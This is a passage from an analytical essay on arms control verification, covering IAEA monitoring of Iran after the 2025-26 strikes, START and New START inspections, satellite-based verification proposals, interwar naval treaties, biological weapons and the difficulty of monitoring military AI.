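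Iran's ambassador to the IAEA gave the board the opposing case in September. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) argued that the attacks had made safe access impossible and that international law excuses a state from duties it cannot perform. Najafi also said that Iran had never suspended its obligations, which appears to conflict with the law of July 2025. The safety argument is reasonable during the fighting but weaker for the eight months between the two wars, when Iran admitted inspectors to undamaged sites and kept them out of the damaged ones.

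### Did inspections help the attackers?

Iran accused the IAEA of breaking confidentiality by giving the United States and Israel details of Iranian nuclear facilities (Fair Observer, *Iran Demands IAEA to Answer for Its Alleged Security Blunder*, 2025). Just before the first strikes, an Iranian outlet had published documents, supposedly stolen from Israel, that it said showed Grossi was cooperating with Israel. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) found no concrete evidence in them, though the newspaper is Israeli and not neutral.

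An Iranian foreign ministry spokesman quoted by Dawn also complained that the IAEA's "biased" reporting had served as a pretext for war. Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, wrote to Grossi that failing to condemn the attack could amount to consent.

Grossi in return accused Iran of having secretly obtained and studied confidential IAEA documents years earlier, as Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) reported days before the war. After the strikes, the agency replied to Iran mainly on legal grounds, saying that cooperation could not depend on the removal of threats, but it offered to take Iran's security concerns into account. Grossi had also told the board on the first day of the war that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities.

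There is no public proof that inspectors' data guided the 2025 bombing, and the attackers hardly needed it to find their main targets. The locations of the plants at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan had been public for years, and Western intelligence had found Fordow before Iran declared it. More detailed information, such as which room or tunnel held the uranium, would have been more useful to the attackers. Whether or not they used inspectors' data, the history of UNSCOM gives Iran a reason to take the risk seriously.

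The risk is greater now because disclosing the uranium's location would also help an attacker target it. In November 2025 the board asked Grossi to report the stock's locations as well as its quantities. When journalists asked whether he would reveal exactly where the uranium was, Grossi said he was bound by the agency's directives but left room to negotiate over Iran's concerns about secrecy, according to the Jerusalem Post. Iran has also complained about an American reward for information on its nuclear programme, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). An inspector who knew where the uranium was would be an obvious person to approach for such information.

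### What satellites could show without inspectors

After the inspectors left, the IAEA relied heavily on commercial satellite images, which were good at showing damage. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that analysts spotted damaged entrance buildings at Natanz three days after the second war began. Later that month they saw severe damage to a plant at Khondab that made heavy water, which some reactors use.

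Satellites could also show activity on the surface, but often not its purpose. In November 2025 one tunnel entrance at Isfahan appeared to be open, with new barriers that could stop a cruise missile from flying straight in, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. By late January 2026 a destroyed building at Natanz had a new roof, which might have protected equipment from the weather or hidden people salvaging it. The IAEA could not tell from above what Iran was doing at such sites.

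The most important picture is a satellite photograph taken on 9 June 2025, before the war, of a truck carrying 18 blue containers into a tunnel at Isfahan. AP's *Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium Likely Is Still at the Isfahan Site* (2026) reports that the containers probably held highly enriched uranium and are probably still there. *Satellite Image Shows Mysterious Cargo at Iranian Nuclear Site in 2025* (Balluffier, 2026) reports that others thought Iran might have staged the delivery to mislead observers. The photograph shows only the outside of the containers, so it cannot show which account is right.

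Grossi has called his account a "best estimate". In March 2026 he estimated that more than half of the highly enriched uranium was at Isfahan, according to PISM's *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium*. The following month AP gave the agency's figure for the Isfahan tunnels as roughly 200 kilograms, which is less than half, about 45%, of the uranium enriched to 60%. The difference is small, but it is about half the amount the agency counts as enough for a bomb, and nobody can weigh the containers to resolve it.

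Satellites are more useful for checking whether anyone is moving the uranium. A diplomatic source told AFP in June 2026 that the IAEA had seen "no more movement" at key sites since the second war began (Space War, *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*). That month, US intelligence sources reported that Iran was collapsing tunnels and laying mines around its stockpile (Crissy, 2026, *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans*). Blocked tunnels would delay inspectors, but they would also make it harder for Iran to remove the uranium unnoticed, since it would have to dig first.

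This helps only if the uranium was in the tunnels to begin with. Boise State Public Radio's *Satellites show damage to Iran's nuclear program* (2025) reported that trucks appeared at Isfahan and Fordow before the American strikes, and that two independent experts thought Iran could have removed uranium. The containers are small enough for an ordinary truck, and satellites did not track every truck.

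The new enrichment plant at Isfahan is an even harder case. Analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, suggested it was probably in a tunnel just north of the city. Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that the plant had been attacked, but Grossi said in April that it had apparently not been hit. In November the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*. Satellites can photograph every tunnel entrance around Isfahan, but they cannot show which one leads to the plant or whether the plant contains centrifuges.

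## START and New START: inspections and satellites together, and the end of inspections

The United States signed START with the Soviet Union in July 1991 and New START with Russia in 2010. Both treaties combined satellite monitoring, as used under SALT, with inspections like those of the INF Treaty. Satellites counted the launchers, each government declared what its launchers carried, and inspectors checked a sample of the declarations. Inspections stopped in 2020 and New START expired in February 2026, so the two countries now have to watch each other's nuclear forces from outside.

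### What START did more strictly

START limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, and its inspection rules ran to 74 pages, according to Mayhew and colleagues. It expired in December 2009, and New START took effect in February 2011. *The New START Treaty*, by the Congressional Research Service, gives the new treaty's limits as 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers, loaded or not, and 1,550 deployed warheads.

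START assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, and the host had to show in up to ten inspections a year that a missile carried no more than that number. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, so removing some lowered a state's total. This change made inspections more important.

In other ways START was stricter:

- It allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, and New START allowed 18.
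- Inspectors lived outside factories that made mobile missiles, as they had under the INF Treaty. The last Americans left Votkinsk when START expired.
- Each side had to display bombers and mobile launchers to satellites on request.
- Each side shared the data from almost all its missile tests. New START required data from at most five launches a year, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.
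- After an exercise in which mobile missiles left their bases, inspectors could visit up to 40% of the bases involved to confirm that the launchers had returned, as the Federation of American Scientists describes.

The Heritage Foundation's *New START* calls the treaty's exchange of test data "a symbolic gesture" and describes its weaker rules on mobile missiles as one of the treaty's most serious faults. The criticism about mobile missiles is stronger, because a mobile launcher has no fixed silo for satellites to find. Test data mattered less than before because inspectors could now count the warheads on a particular missile.

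Supporters of New START denied that it meaningfully reduced inspections. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that one of its inspections could do the work of two under START, and that inspectors had 35 Russian sites to cover instead of 70 across four former Soviet republics. It quotes Admiral Mullen, then the top American military officer, as saying that there would be almost twice as many inspections per site. His claim holds only if the ten inspections that combined two tasks count double. Otherwise, the rate rose from 0.4 to about 0.5 inspections per site each year.

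### One warhead inspection

Of the 18 inspections a year, up to ten were "Type One" visits to bases with deployed missiles or bombers. The other eight, "Type Two", covered places such as storage depots, test ranges and closed bases. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* sets out the procedure for counting warheads. For American inspectors checking a Russian missile in a silo, it worked like this:

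1. Before the visit, the Americans already had Russia's declared data, which both sides exchanged every six months and updated with notifications. The data included the coordinates of every silo and a unique identifier for every missile.
2. The team landed in Russia and named the base it wanted to see within four hours. Russia then had one hour to freeze activity there. No missile, mobile launcher or large closed vehicle could leave, and nobody could start adding or removing warheads.
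3. At the base, the Russians declared how many warheads each deployed missile there carried, and the inspectors picked one missile. They used a satellite navigation receiver to confirm that they were at the right silo.
4. The inspectors watched the silo door open, normally from no more than 50 metres away. If the Russians took the missile's front section elsewhere, the inspectors followed it without losing sight of the vehicle. They could also search the vehicle and the building for spare warheads.
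5. The Russians removed the nose cone out of sight and put a cover over each reentry vehicle, while the inspectors watched or sealed the exits.
6. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to look, from no more than five metres away. The inspectors counted the covered shapes and compared the total with the declared number.

Sometimes the host said that another object on the front section was not nuclear. It could prove this with a neutron detector, because plutonium gives off neutrons. The operators first measured the background, at least 50 metres away, and calculated a threshold:

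threshold = b + 4√b

Here b is the average background count. If it was 100, the threshold was 140, and an object that gave 140 counts or fewer passed as non-nuclear. Such a count varies randomly by about its square root, so an ordinary object would very rarely exceed the threshold by chance. The test checked only whether an object was non-nuclear and revealed almost nothing about the design of a warhead.

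The United States used hard covers on its Trident submarine missiles, and Russian inspectors were unhappy because they suspected that a missile might carry more than the eight warheads they could count, according to Morić and Korda.

### How the pieces fitted together

An inspection covered one missile, but notifications, identifiers and satellites made it hard to cheat with the rest. Russia had to give notice 48 hours before a new solid-fuel missile left its factory, so American satellites could look for it. The missile's identifier then had to match later notifications about where it was. If inspectors found a missile that was recorded at another base or not recorded at all, they would have strong evidence of a violation. Satellites could also look for undeclared silos and bases, which inspectors had no right to visit.

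Sampling was enough to deter large-scale cheating. If Russia had put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles, American inspectors making ten random counts a year would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in the first year and a 96% chance within three years. A single overloaded missile would probably have escaped notice, but it would have mattered little when each side could deploy 1,550 warheads.

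Mobile launchers were a weak point. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, later acknowledged that Russia often had time to drive them out of the base in the hour before the freeze.

In the treaty's first year, each side used all 18 of its inspections, according to the U.S. State Department. By early 2023 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections in total and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. The maximum over nine years would have been 324 inspections, so both sides had used almost all of those available before the pandemic.

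### How access ended

The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19, and the inspections never resumed. Data exchanges and notifications continued. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia said it was temporarily closing its sites to inspectors.

In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). He also accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases with drones. This is almost exactly the transparency–security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, though refusing inspections was also an easy way to punish Washington for arming Ukraine.

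Russia promised to stay within the limits but stopped sending data. The United States responded by withholding its own data, notifications and test information. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Trump did not commit to this, and New START expired on 5 February 2026.

Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Trump called New START a "bad deal" and wanted a modernised treaty. DiNanno, the American official who accused China of a nuclear test, said that even a legal extension would not have benefited the United States, because the treaty did not include China or cover Russia's shorter-range weapons. China has refused to join talks on a new treaty.

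On the day the treaty expired, the two militaries agreed to reopen a high-level channel that had been closed since 2021. But in August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026) that there was no arms control dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

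### What satellites can still count

Losing inspectors affects some estimates much more than others.

| What a government wants to know | How well satellites can tell without help |
|---|---|
| Number of missile silos | Very well |
| Number of missile submarines and heavy bombers | Well, since both are large and few factories make them |
| Number of mobile launchers | Less well, since they move and can hide |
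| Whether a closed silo holds a missile | Poorly, unless the satellite catches crews loading it |
| Warheads on each missile | Not directly; past tests suggest a maximum |
| Warheads in storage | Poorly |

Digging one American Minuteman silo produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. In 2021 private analysts used commercial satellite images to find hundreds of new silos in northern China in about two months. But *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), reports that outside experts believe China has loaded only about 30 of roughly 350 new silos. Counting silos alone could therefore overstate the number of missiles in them more than tenfold.

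Estimates of deployed warheads become less reliable with time. A count from 2019 was still reliable in 2020, but crews have since had years to open the missiles and add warheads. Morić and Korda warn that each side could add hundreds, and perhaps double its deployed total within a few years. Estimates of stored warheads were never reliable, because New START did not limit shorter-range weapons or let inspectors into storage sites. Public estimates of Russia's shorter-range warheads range from 1,000 to 2,000.

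In January 2025, nearly five years after the last inspections, the State Department still had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits. Morić and Korda take this to show that remote monitoring could detect significant violations. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the finding covered only large-scale activity, and seeing no violation does not show that analysts would have detected one. The analysts also had nine years of inspection results to work from, which they will not have for Russia's newest missiles.

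### Cooperative technical means

Morić and Korda propose an interim agreement that would restore some of the lost information without sending inspectors to missile bases. It could be a treaty or an informal arrangement, and other nuclear states could join. The United States and Russia would first recommit to New START's limits, resume data exchanges and notifications, and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. They would then help those satellites see more:

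- **Silos and submarines.** The watching side would choose a launcher and a time, and the host would open the silo door or submarine hatch as a satellite passed over.
- **Bombers and mobile launchers.** The host would paint codes on them that satellites could read. It could remove the markings from mobile launchers before they went on patrol.
- **Deployed warheads.** The host would take the nose cone off a chosen missile and leave the reentry vehicles in view. Alternatively, both sides could agree to count a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile.
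- **Stored warheads.** The host would block the doors of storage bunkers with concrete, or lay sand or metal chains across the roads, so that satellites could detect any traffic.

Some of this revives practices from SALT II and START, but satellites have improved a great deal since then. An open silo door is visible in images with a resolution of 1.2 to 2.5 metres, and today's commercial satellites can achieve 30 centimetres. A study from 2000 estimated that loading a large Russian missile into its silo took about 12 hours, so satellites that pass over more often than that should have a good chance of seeing the cranes and trucks.

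Radar can also reveal traffic that no satellite photographed. A radar satellite records the phase of each echo, which is the point the returning wave has reached in its cycle. If the ground stays undisturbed between two passes, the pattern of phases stays almost the same. A truck crossing a sandy road changes the pattern, so its tracks show up when analysts compare the images from the two passes. With many images, this method can detect movements of a few millimetres.

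The proposal is weakest on warheads. An American reentry vehicle is about 55 centimetres wide at its base, so it would be only about two pixels wide in the best ordinary commercial image. The most advanced American spy satellites can do better, as analysts learned in 2019 when Trump posted a secret photograph of a failed Iranian launch. The photograph's resolution was about 10 centimetres. Governments could publish commercial pictures as proof of a violation, which is one attraction of the proposal, but for warheads they would need the secret ones. Russia also has poorer satellites than the United States, so it might expose its missiles and learn less in return.

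Even an open launcher can be ambiguous. Morić and Korda include a commercial image of a submarine with five open hatches, where the bumps inside could be missiles or just protective seals. They suggest lighting the silos or painting the missiles, but a cheater could put an inflatable dummy in a silo or cover a real missile to make the silo look empty. Clouds could also delay a picture for several days, giving the host time to remove warheads.

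Satellites could not tell a real warhead from a decoy either, but the count would still set an upper limit on the number of real warheads. Losing the declared numbers would matter more, and the proposal keeps those. Morić and Korda write at one point that New START inspectors could not compare their count with an earlier declaration, but the treaty's annex required that comparison.

They write that the whole system could match New START's transparency, but elsewhere accept that it would at first be less likely to detect violations and would miss small ones. Only the more modest claim is convincing. The plan for stored warheads still needs some inspectors, since it begins with visits to confirm that certain sites are empty.

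Morić and Korda expect few political objections because no foreigners would enter missile bases. That may be too optimistic, because Russia would still have to show its missiles at times chosen by a government it accuses of seeking its defeat, and other countries' satellites could watch too. Displaying bombers has looked riskier since June 2025, when Ukrainian drones hit Russian bombers parked in the open at several bases. New START did not require Russia to park bombers outside, but a new promise to keep them visible might.

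In Coe and Vaynman's model, the proposal is a mild form of open monitoring. It gives away less than an inspection does, because a satellite camera cannot record conversations or show how guards work, but it also detects less. It would suit two governments that need only moderate confidence. The United States and Russia fit that description better now than they would if they were cutting to a few dozen warheads each.

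### Proof without a partner

Patton and Podvig suggest "demonstrative verification" for a state that can find nobody to negotiate with. The state makes a public promise, publishes a procedure for proving that it is keeping it, and carries out the procedure where commercial satellites can see. In their main example, a state with 300 silos promises to keep missiles in no more than 100 of them.

The state publishes a list of all 300 silos and makes a secret list of 200 that are empty. It then publishes a hash of each entry on the secret list. A hash is a string of characters that anyone can later check against the entry but cannot use to work out the entry. Each entry must also include some secret random text, or outsiders could identify the silo by trying all 300 names. The procedure adapts Philippe, Glaser and Felten's method for committing to a list without revealing it.

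Every six months a public source of random numbers selects two entries. Patton and Podvig suggest a Chilean service that uses data from earthquakes and Santiago's buses, or the EuroMillions lottery. The state reveals both entries and opens one of the two silos. It could leave the door open long enough for satellites to photograph it. Leaving it open would itself be good evidence that the silo holds no nuclear missile, since no state would leave one exposed to the weather. The state could also livestream the opening and paint a pattern beside the silo for satellites to find later.

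If a cheater had 150 missiles, at least 50 of its 200 "empty" entries would be false. If those entries named loaded silos, each demonstration would have a 25% chance of exposing one, and five years of demonstrations would have a 94% chance. But the cheater could list 50 of its 150 empty silos twice. Every silo it opened would then be empty, and it would be caught only if the draw picked both copies of the same entry, a chance of about 1 in 400. Patton and Podvig draw two entries to discourage this and accept that the chance of finding a duplicate is small. The state would need a better way to prove that no silo appears twice.

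The interval also looks too long. They would select the silo a day in advance because they think a state could not remove a missile in that time. But they also estimate that removing the warheads takes several hours and removing the missile takes several more, so a day could be enough. The plan therefore relies on the chance that satellites might see the work, and a shorter interval would be safer.

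The idea has a clear advantage over cooperative technical means because a state can start alone. A random draw and public images would also be harder to dismiss than Russia's 2019 display of its 9M729 missile. But the state still writes the rules, and a rival that doubts them has no right to ask for anything else. Patton and Podvig also suggest placing barriers in front of warhead bunkers during a crisis to show that nobody is taking weapons out. That may be more practical, because the message is simple and satellites already watch the bunkers. Both ideas still need field tests, which Patton and Podvig outline.

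### Can verification be scored?

A group at Uppsala University has tried to measure how thorough different agreements are. In a two-day research event in April 2026, Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features:

- the number of monitoring mechanisms
- how much access inspectors get
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or refuse them
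- provisions for national technical means
- how many stages of a weapon's life the monitoring covers

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access count most toward an agreement's score. START scores highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84, the INF Treaty at 53.74 and the 2015 Iran deal at 48.82. The Open Skies Treaty scores 36.47 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. Agreements on more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on average, but there are many exceptions, which Wan and colleagues attribute mainly to politics. They argue that the American–Soviet treaties scored well because both sides had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks.

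The ranking is a reasonable summary of what treaties provide on paper, though the weights are judgements and two decimal places suggest more precision than the method has. It does not measure whether anyone carries out the inspections. New START would score 56.84 both in 2019, when inspectors were counting warheads, and in 2024, when they had been shut out for four years. The score also leaves out how good a state's satellites are, how easy the weapon is to see, and what secrets an inspection would expose. SALT I had no inspections, but satellites could check its main limits, so a higher score would not necessarily have made it a better agreement.

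## Ships, aircraft, microbes and computer chips: how civilian use changes monitoring

How well a state can monitor a weapon depends partly on how much the weapon resembles something civilian. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors. It helped that nobody could mistake a battleship for a cargo ship. They failed to limit aircraft, partly because a factory that built airliners could soon switch to bombers. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe develop a general theory of such differences and test it on 24 military technologies. They expect AI to be among the hardest to control, though chips and data centres may be easier to monitor than the software that runs on them.

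### Counting battleships from outside

In 1921 the United States invited the other main naval powers to a conference in Washington. According to the U.S. Navy's account, these governments' voters had tired of high military spending. The treaty they signed the next year capped the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, covered smaller warships. A destroyer could weigh no more than 1,850 tons and carry no gun larger than 5 inches. According to EBSCO, these limits kept states from building bigger ships and calling them destroyers.

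Governments expected spies and newspapers to reveal any serious cheating. France observed at Washington that it was difficult to start building a ship "without the world knowing it", as Coe and Vaynman report. The British Admiralty, which ran the navy, wrote in 1932 that inspections were "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. It accepted that spies would miss small excesses in tonnage but expected to hear about large ones.

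The Admiralty had good reason to be confident about the number of ships, but it was too confident about tonnage and guns. A ship's tonnage is the weight of water it pushes aside. This is roughly proportional to the ship's length times its width times its depth below the waterline, with an adjustment for the shape of the hull. A spy can estimate length and width from a photograph, but the depth is hidden underwater. If a ship declared at 35,000 tons sat 9.5 metres deep instead of 8, it would weigh about 41,600 tons.

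Actual cheating was on this scale or larger. Germany declared the battleship Bismarck at 35,000 tons, but *The Sinking of The Bismarck* (Pope, 2018) gives its real weight as 41,700 tons, 19% more. Japan listed the aircraft carriers Soryu and Hiryu at roughly 10,000 tons each, but each weighed at least 50% more. The treaties capped Japan's total carrier tonnage, and Japan was building at least three carriers' worth of tonnage while reporting two.

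A determined government could hide even the size of a ship's guns, which the Admiralty had thought obvious. Edwin Layton, an intelligence officer with the US Pacific Fleet, believed that Japan's Yamato-class battleships had 16-inch guns until a captured Japanese naval clerk revealed the deception in 1944, according to NavWeaps, a website on naval weapons. The guns were about 18 inches. Japan built these ships after leaving the treaties, so they broke no rule.

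Japan's withdrawal, rather than the discovery of cheating, ended the treaties. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, and its delegates walked out of the last naval conference in January 1936. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders took this calmly because they expected to win any arms race that followed. Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog, acknowledges extensive cheating but says it is unfair to call the treaties ineffective. That seems right. Coe and Vaynman's claim that outsiders could easily monitor large warships holds for the number each state had, which mattered most, but much less well for each ship's weight and armament.

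### Aircraft, armies and the bare cupboard

The United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended and the military one began. British officials complained in 1921 of "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation". Aerial photographs might have shown how many bombers a country had, but not how many more its factories could build in a war. Armies posed a similar problem, because conscription gave a country a large pool of trained civilians. The British noted that any German man of military age was a potential soldier.

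Inspectors could have helped. After the First World War, Allied officials supervised Germany's disarmament on site, and both Britain and France thought this had worked. But Germany, much like Iraq after 2003, had lost a war and had little choice but to accept the inspectors.

Britain did not want inspectors at home. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. The minister in charge of the navy called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Officials worried especially about France finding out, even though it was a friend, because Britain had promised in the Locarno Treaty of 1925 to help defend France against a German attack, and evidence of British weakness would have made that promise less believable. Coe and Vaynman's model has only two players,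 so it cannot represent the risk that an ally would lose confidence.

British resistance to inspections was certainly an obstacle to general disarmament, and Coe and Vaynman conclude that it defeated the attempts. But better inspections would not have settled the disagreement between France, which wanted inspections in order to keep Germany weaker than itself, and Germany, which would not accept permanent inferiority.

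In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman mention another possibility, a ban on making any motor vehicles, civilian or military. Spies might then have been enough to monitor the ban, since they would not have had to tell army lorries from farm lorries. No government would have accepted the economic damage, but the example shows that a broader rule can be easier to monitor than a narrow one, if states can do without what it bans.

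### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe separate two effects of civilian use. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on how different the military and civilian versions look, whether they come from the same production process, whether states deploy them differently, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, an agreement needs more monitoring.

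Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. It tends to be high when the technology is cheap and has many uses. High integration makes inspections riskier because inspectors can learn more about things the agreement does not cover. An inspector checking a civilian factory for armed drones, for example, might also learn how it makes the power systems for its commercial drones. In the bargaining model, high integration therefore lowers the maximum openness that states will accept, while low distinguishability raises the minimum that an agreement needs.

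| | Military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart | Military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Few obstacles to an agreement. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | Inspections are necessary but reveal little else. Example: nuclear plants |
| **Many uses** | States monitor from a distance or restrict inspections. Example: warships | The "dead zone", where inspections are necessary but reveal too much. Example: anti-satellite weapons since 1970 |

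Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for both missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s its missiles sat in silos, while its larger space rockets flew from well-known launch centres. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the earlier confusion was a major reason the missile freeze of 1964 failed, and that it cleared up for reasons largely unrelated to better satellites. Vaynman's earlier article with Coe had credited satellites. Satellites improved in the same years that missiles and space rockets became more distinct, so we cannot tell from this case which change mattered more.

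Nuclear plants need inspections because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But such plants usually stand apart from other industry and from military bases, so inspectors learn little about a country's other forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. This is a good explanation of why many states accept IAEA inspections, but it fits Iran less well, because the nuclear sites there are themselves what an enemy wants to bomb.

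Where weapons are easy to recognise but widely used, states have often limited where inspectors may go. Under the Korean armistice of 1953, for instance, inspection teams could count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

Anti-satellite weapons are the worst case for monitoring because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. During talks in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused, but struggled to say how the Soviets could check that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections could create "an unacceptable risk" by revealing information about American space systems.

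### How 24 technologies compare

Vaynman and Volpe's dataset covers all 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms in the modern era. Because some of these technologies changed over time, they make up 29 cases. Two are in the easiest box, six in the box for nuclear plants, 16 in the box for warships, and five in the dead zone.

Vaynman and Volpe find strong support for their theory in 23 cases and call another five neutral. In the neutral cases, either states had other reasons not to want limits, as with hypersonic vehicles, or victors imposed limits on a defeated country, as with airships. The remaining case is modern biological weapons, which are covered by an agreement despite being in the dead zone. They count this as moderate support because the agreement has no means of verification.

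The total of 23 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Vaynman and Volpe coded the cases themselves and some of their coding is generous. They count motor vehicles as strong support because no agreement limits them. The dataset records attempts to negotiate limits on drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons, but none on motor vehicles.

Aircraft are a bigger problem. Vaynman and Volpe code them as distinguishable for the whole period from 1903 to 2020, but Coe and Vaynman had earlier blamed the interwar failure on how hard it was to tell civilian and military aircraft apart. The earlier account fits the documents better, and it would put interwar aircraft in the dead zone, where the theory predicts failure. Modern warplanes look much less like airliners, so the simplest fix would be to split aircraft into two periods, as the dataset already does for rockets and drones.

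### Why nobody inspects for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans states from making or keeping microbes and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspections. Whether a state has violated it depends largely on purpose, because the convention allows microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have a protective or other peaceful justification. The same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and a state can grow a large stock from a tiny sample.

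Governments did try to add inspections. In 1992 and 1993 a committee of government experts examined 21 possible measures, from satellite surveillance to on-site sampling and staff interviews, and concluded that some of them would help. From 1995 to 2001 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have sent inspectors to declared sites regularly and let them investigate suspicious ones. In July 2001 the US government rejected both the draft and the approach behind it. It argued that the protocol would not improve compliance and would harm American security and commercial interests.

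The Americans objected that inspections would detect too little and expose too much, which fits the dead zone well. But the negotiators also disagreed about export controls, a dispute about trade as much as about inspections. Critics of the American decision thought it undermined efforts to stop such weapons from spreading.

The theory's codes alone cannot explain why chemical weapons are monitored differently from modern biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe code both as hard to distinguish from civilian technology, with few military uses but many civilian ones. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has intrusive inspections, and the dataset puts chemical weapons in the same box as nuclear plants instead of the dead zone.

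One likely reason is that a chemical arsenal can run to hundreds of tonnes, as Iraq's did, and stocks of that size need large plants and stores. Chemical companies also pressed for limits on the inspections to protect their trade secrets, so the final rules were acceptable to the industry.

Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, put more weight on politics. They looked at 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, found that nearly 40% had no oversight, and call this a political choice. They fear that states will treat military AI as they have treated biological weapons, signing treaties and reporting voluntarily while nobody checks. The fear is reasonable, but the 40% figure does not show that those agreements went unmonitored. States monitored the naval treaties, which had no provision for inspections. The article also places SALT in an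 era of independent inspection, although SALT relied on each side's own satellites.

### New monitoring tools

Civilian technology also changes the tools that states use for monitoring. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman judges a new tool by three effects:

- **Unilateral reach** is how much closed monitoring can observe. Improving it makes agreements easier, because the watched state gives up nothing extra by signing.
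- **Demonstrable control** is the ability to limit what a tool collects and to prove it to the watched state. Engineers can fix a camera's resolution and field of view, but nobody can stop a human inspector from looking around.
- **Concealment** is how far a technology helps the watched state to hide things. Hiding violations makes agreements harder, but hiding unrelated secrets makes inspections safer.

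Small, cheap satellites help monitoring because they let states see more from outside. Drones are useful for spying but less suitable for agreed inspections, because they can change course and the host cannot easily confirm what they record. 3D printing could let a state make banned parts in a small workshop, but the printers' digital files could show inspectors exactly what the state had made.

Vaynman is more pessimistic about AI as a monitoring tool. It can search satellite images much faster than people. But a host would not know what the software might work out from harmless-looking data, and the monitoring state would be reluctant to reveal how it worked. A cheater could also use AI to forge images, or exploit weaknesses in the monitoring software. Researchers have made image-recognition software misread a street sign by putting stickers on the sign, and a state might disguise a tank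 in a similar way.

Image recognition has improved a great deal since the article appeared in 2021, but better software does not solve the problem of proving what it collects, and may make that harder. Vaynman suggests that rivals build such tools together from the start. An older instrument may also be more acceptable than a better new one, because both sides already understand what it can do.

### Where AI belongs

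Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any evidence of their purpose hidden in the code. They also expect the armed forces and the economy to use AI so widely that showing the code to inspectors would also reveal much else. They therefore suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess. Other states can observe behaviour more easily than possessions, but they can respond only after the damage is done.

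This is a forecast, because the dataset does not include AI. Vaynman and Volpe call the obstacles "insurmountable", a stronger claim than five dead-zone cases can support. They also treat AI as a single technology, although its parts differ in ways that matter for monitoring.

Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish between hardware and software. Developers create an AI model by training it on large amounts of data, which for leading models takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks. Running the finished model takes far less computing power. Chips are physical objects, and only a few countries control key steps in making them. A cheater would also need a great many chips, so controls could work even if they missed some.

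Software is much harder to control. A state could show inspectors a permitted program and replace it after they left. A trained model is a file that others can copy, steal or publish. When Meta tried to restrict access to its LLaMA model, someone leaked it online. Lamberth and Scharre note that controlling chips does much less to limit who uses a model once it is public.

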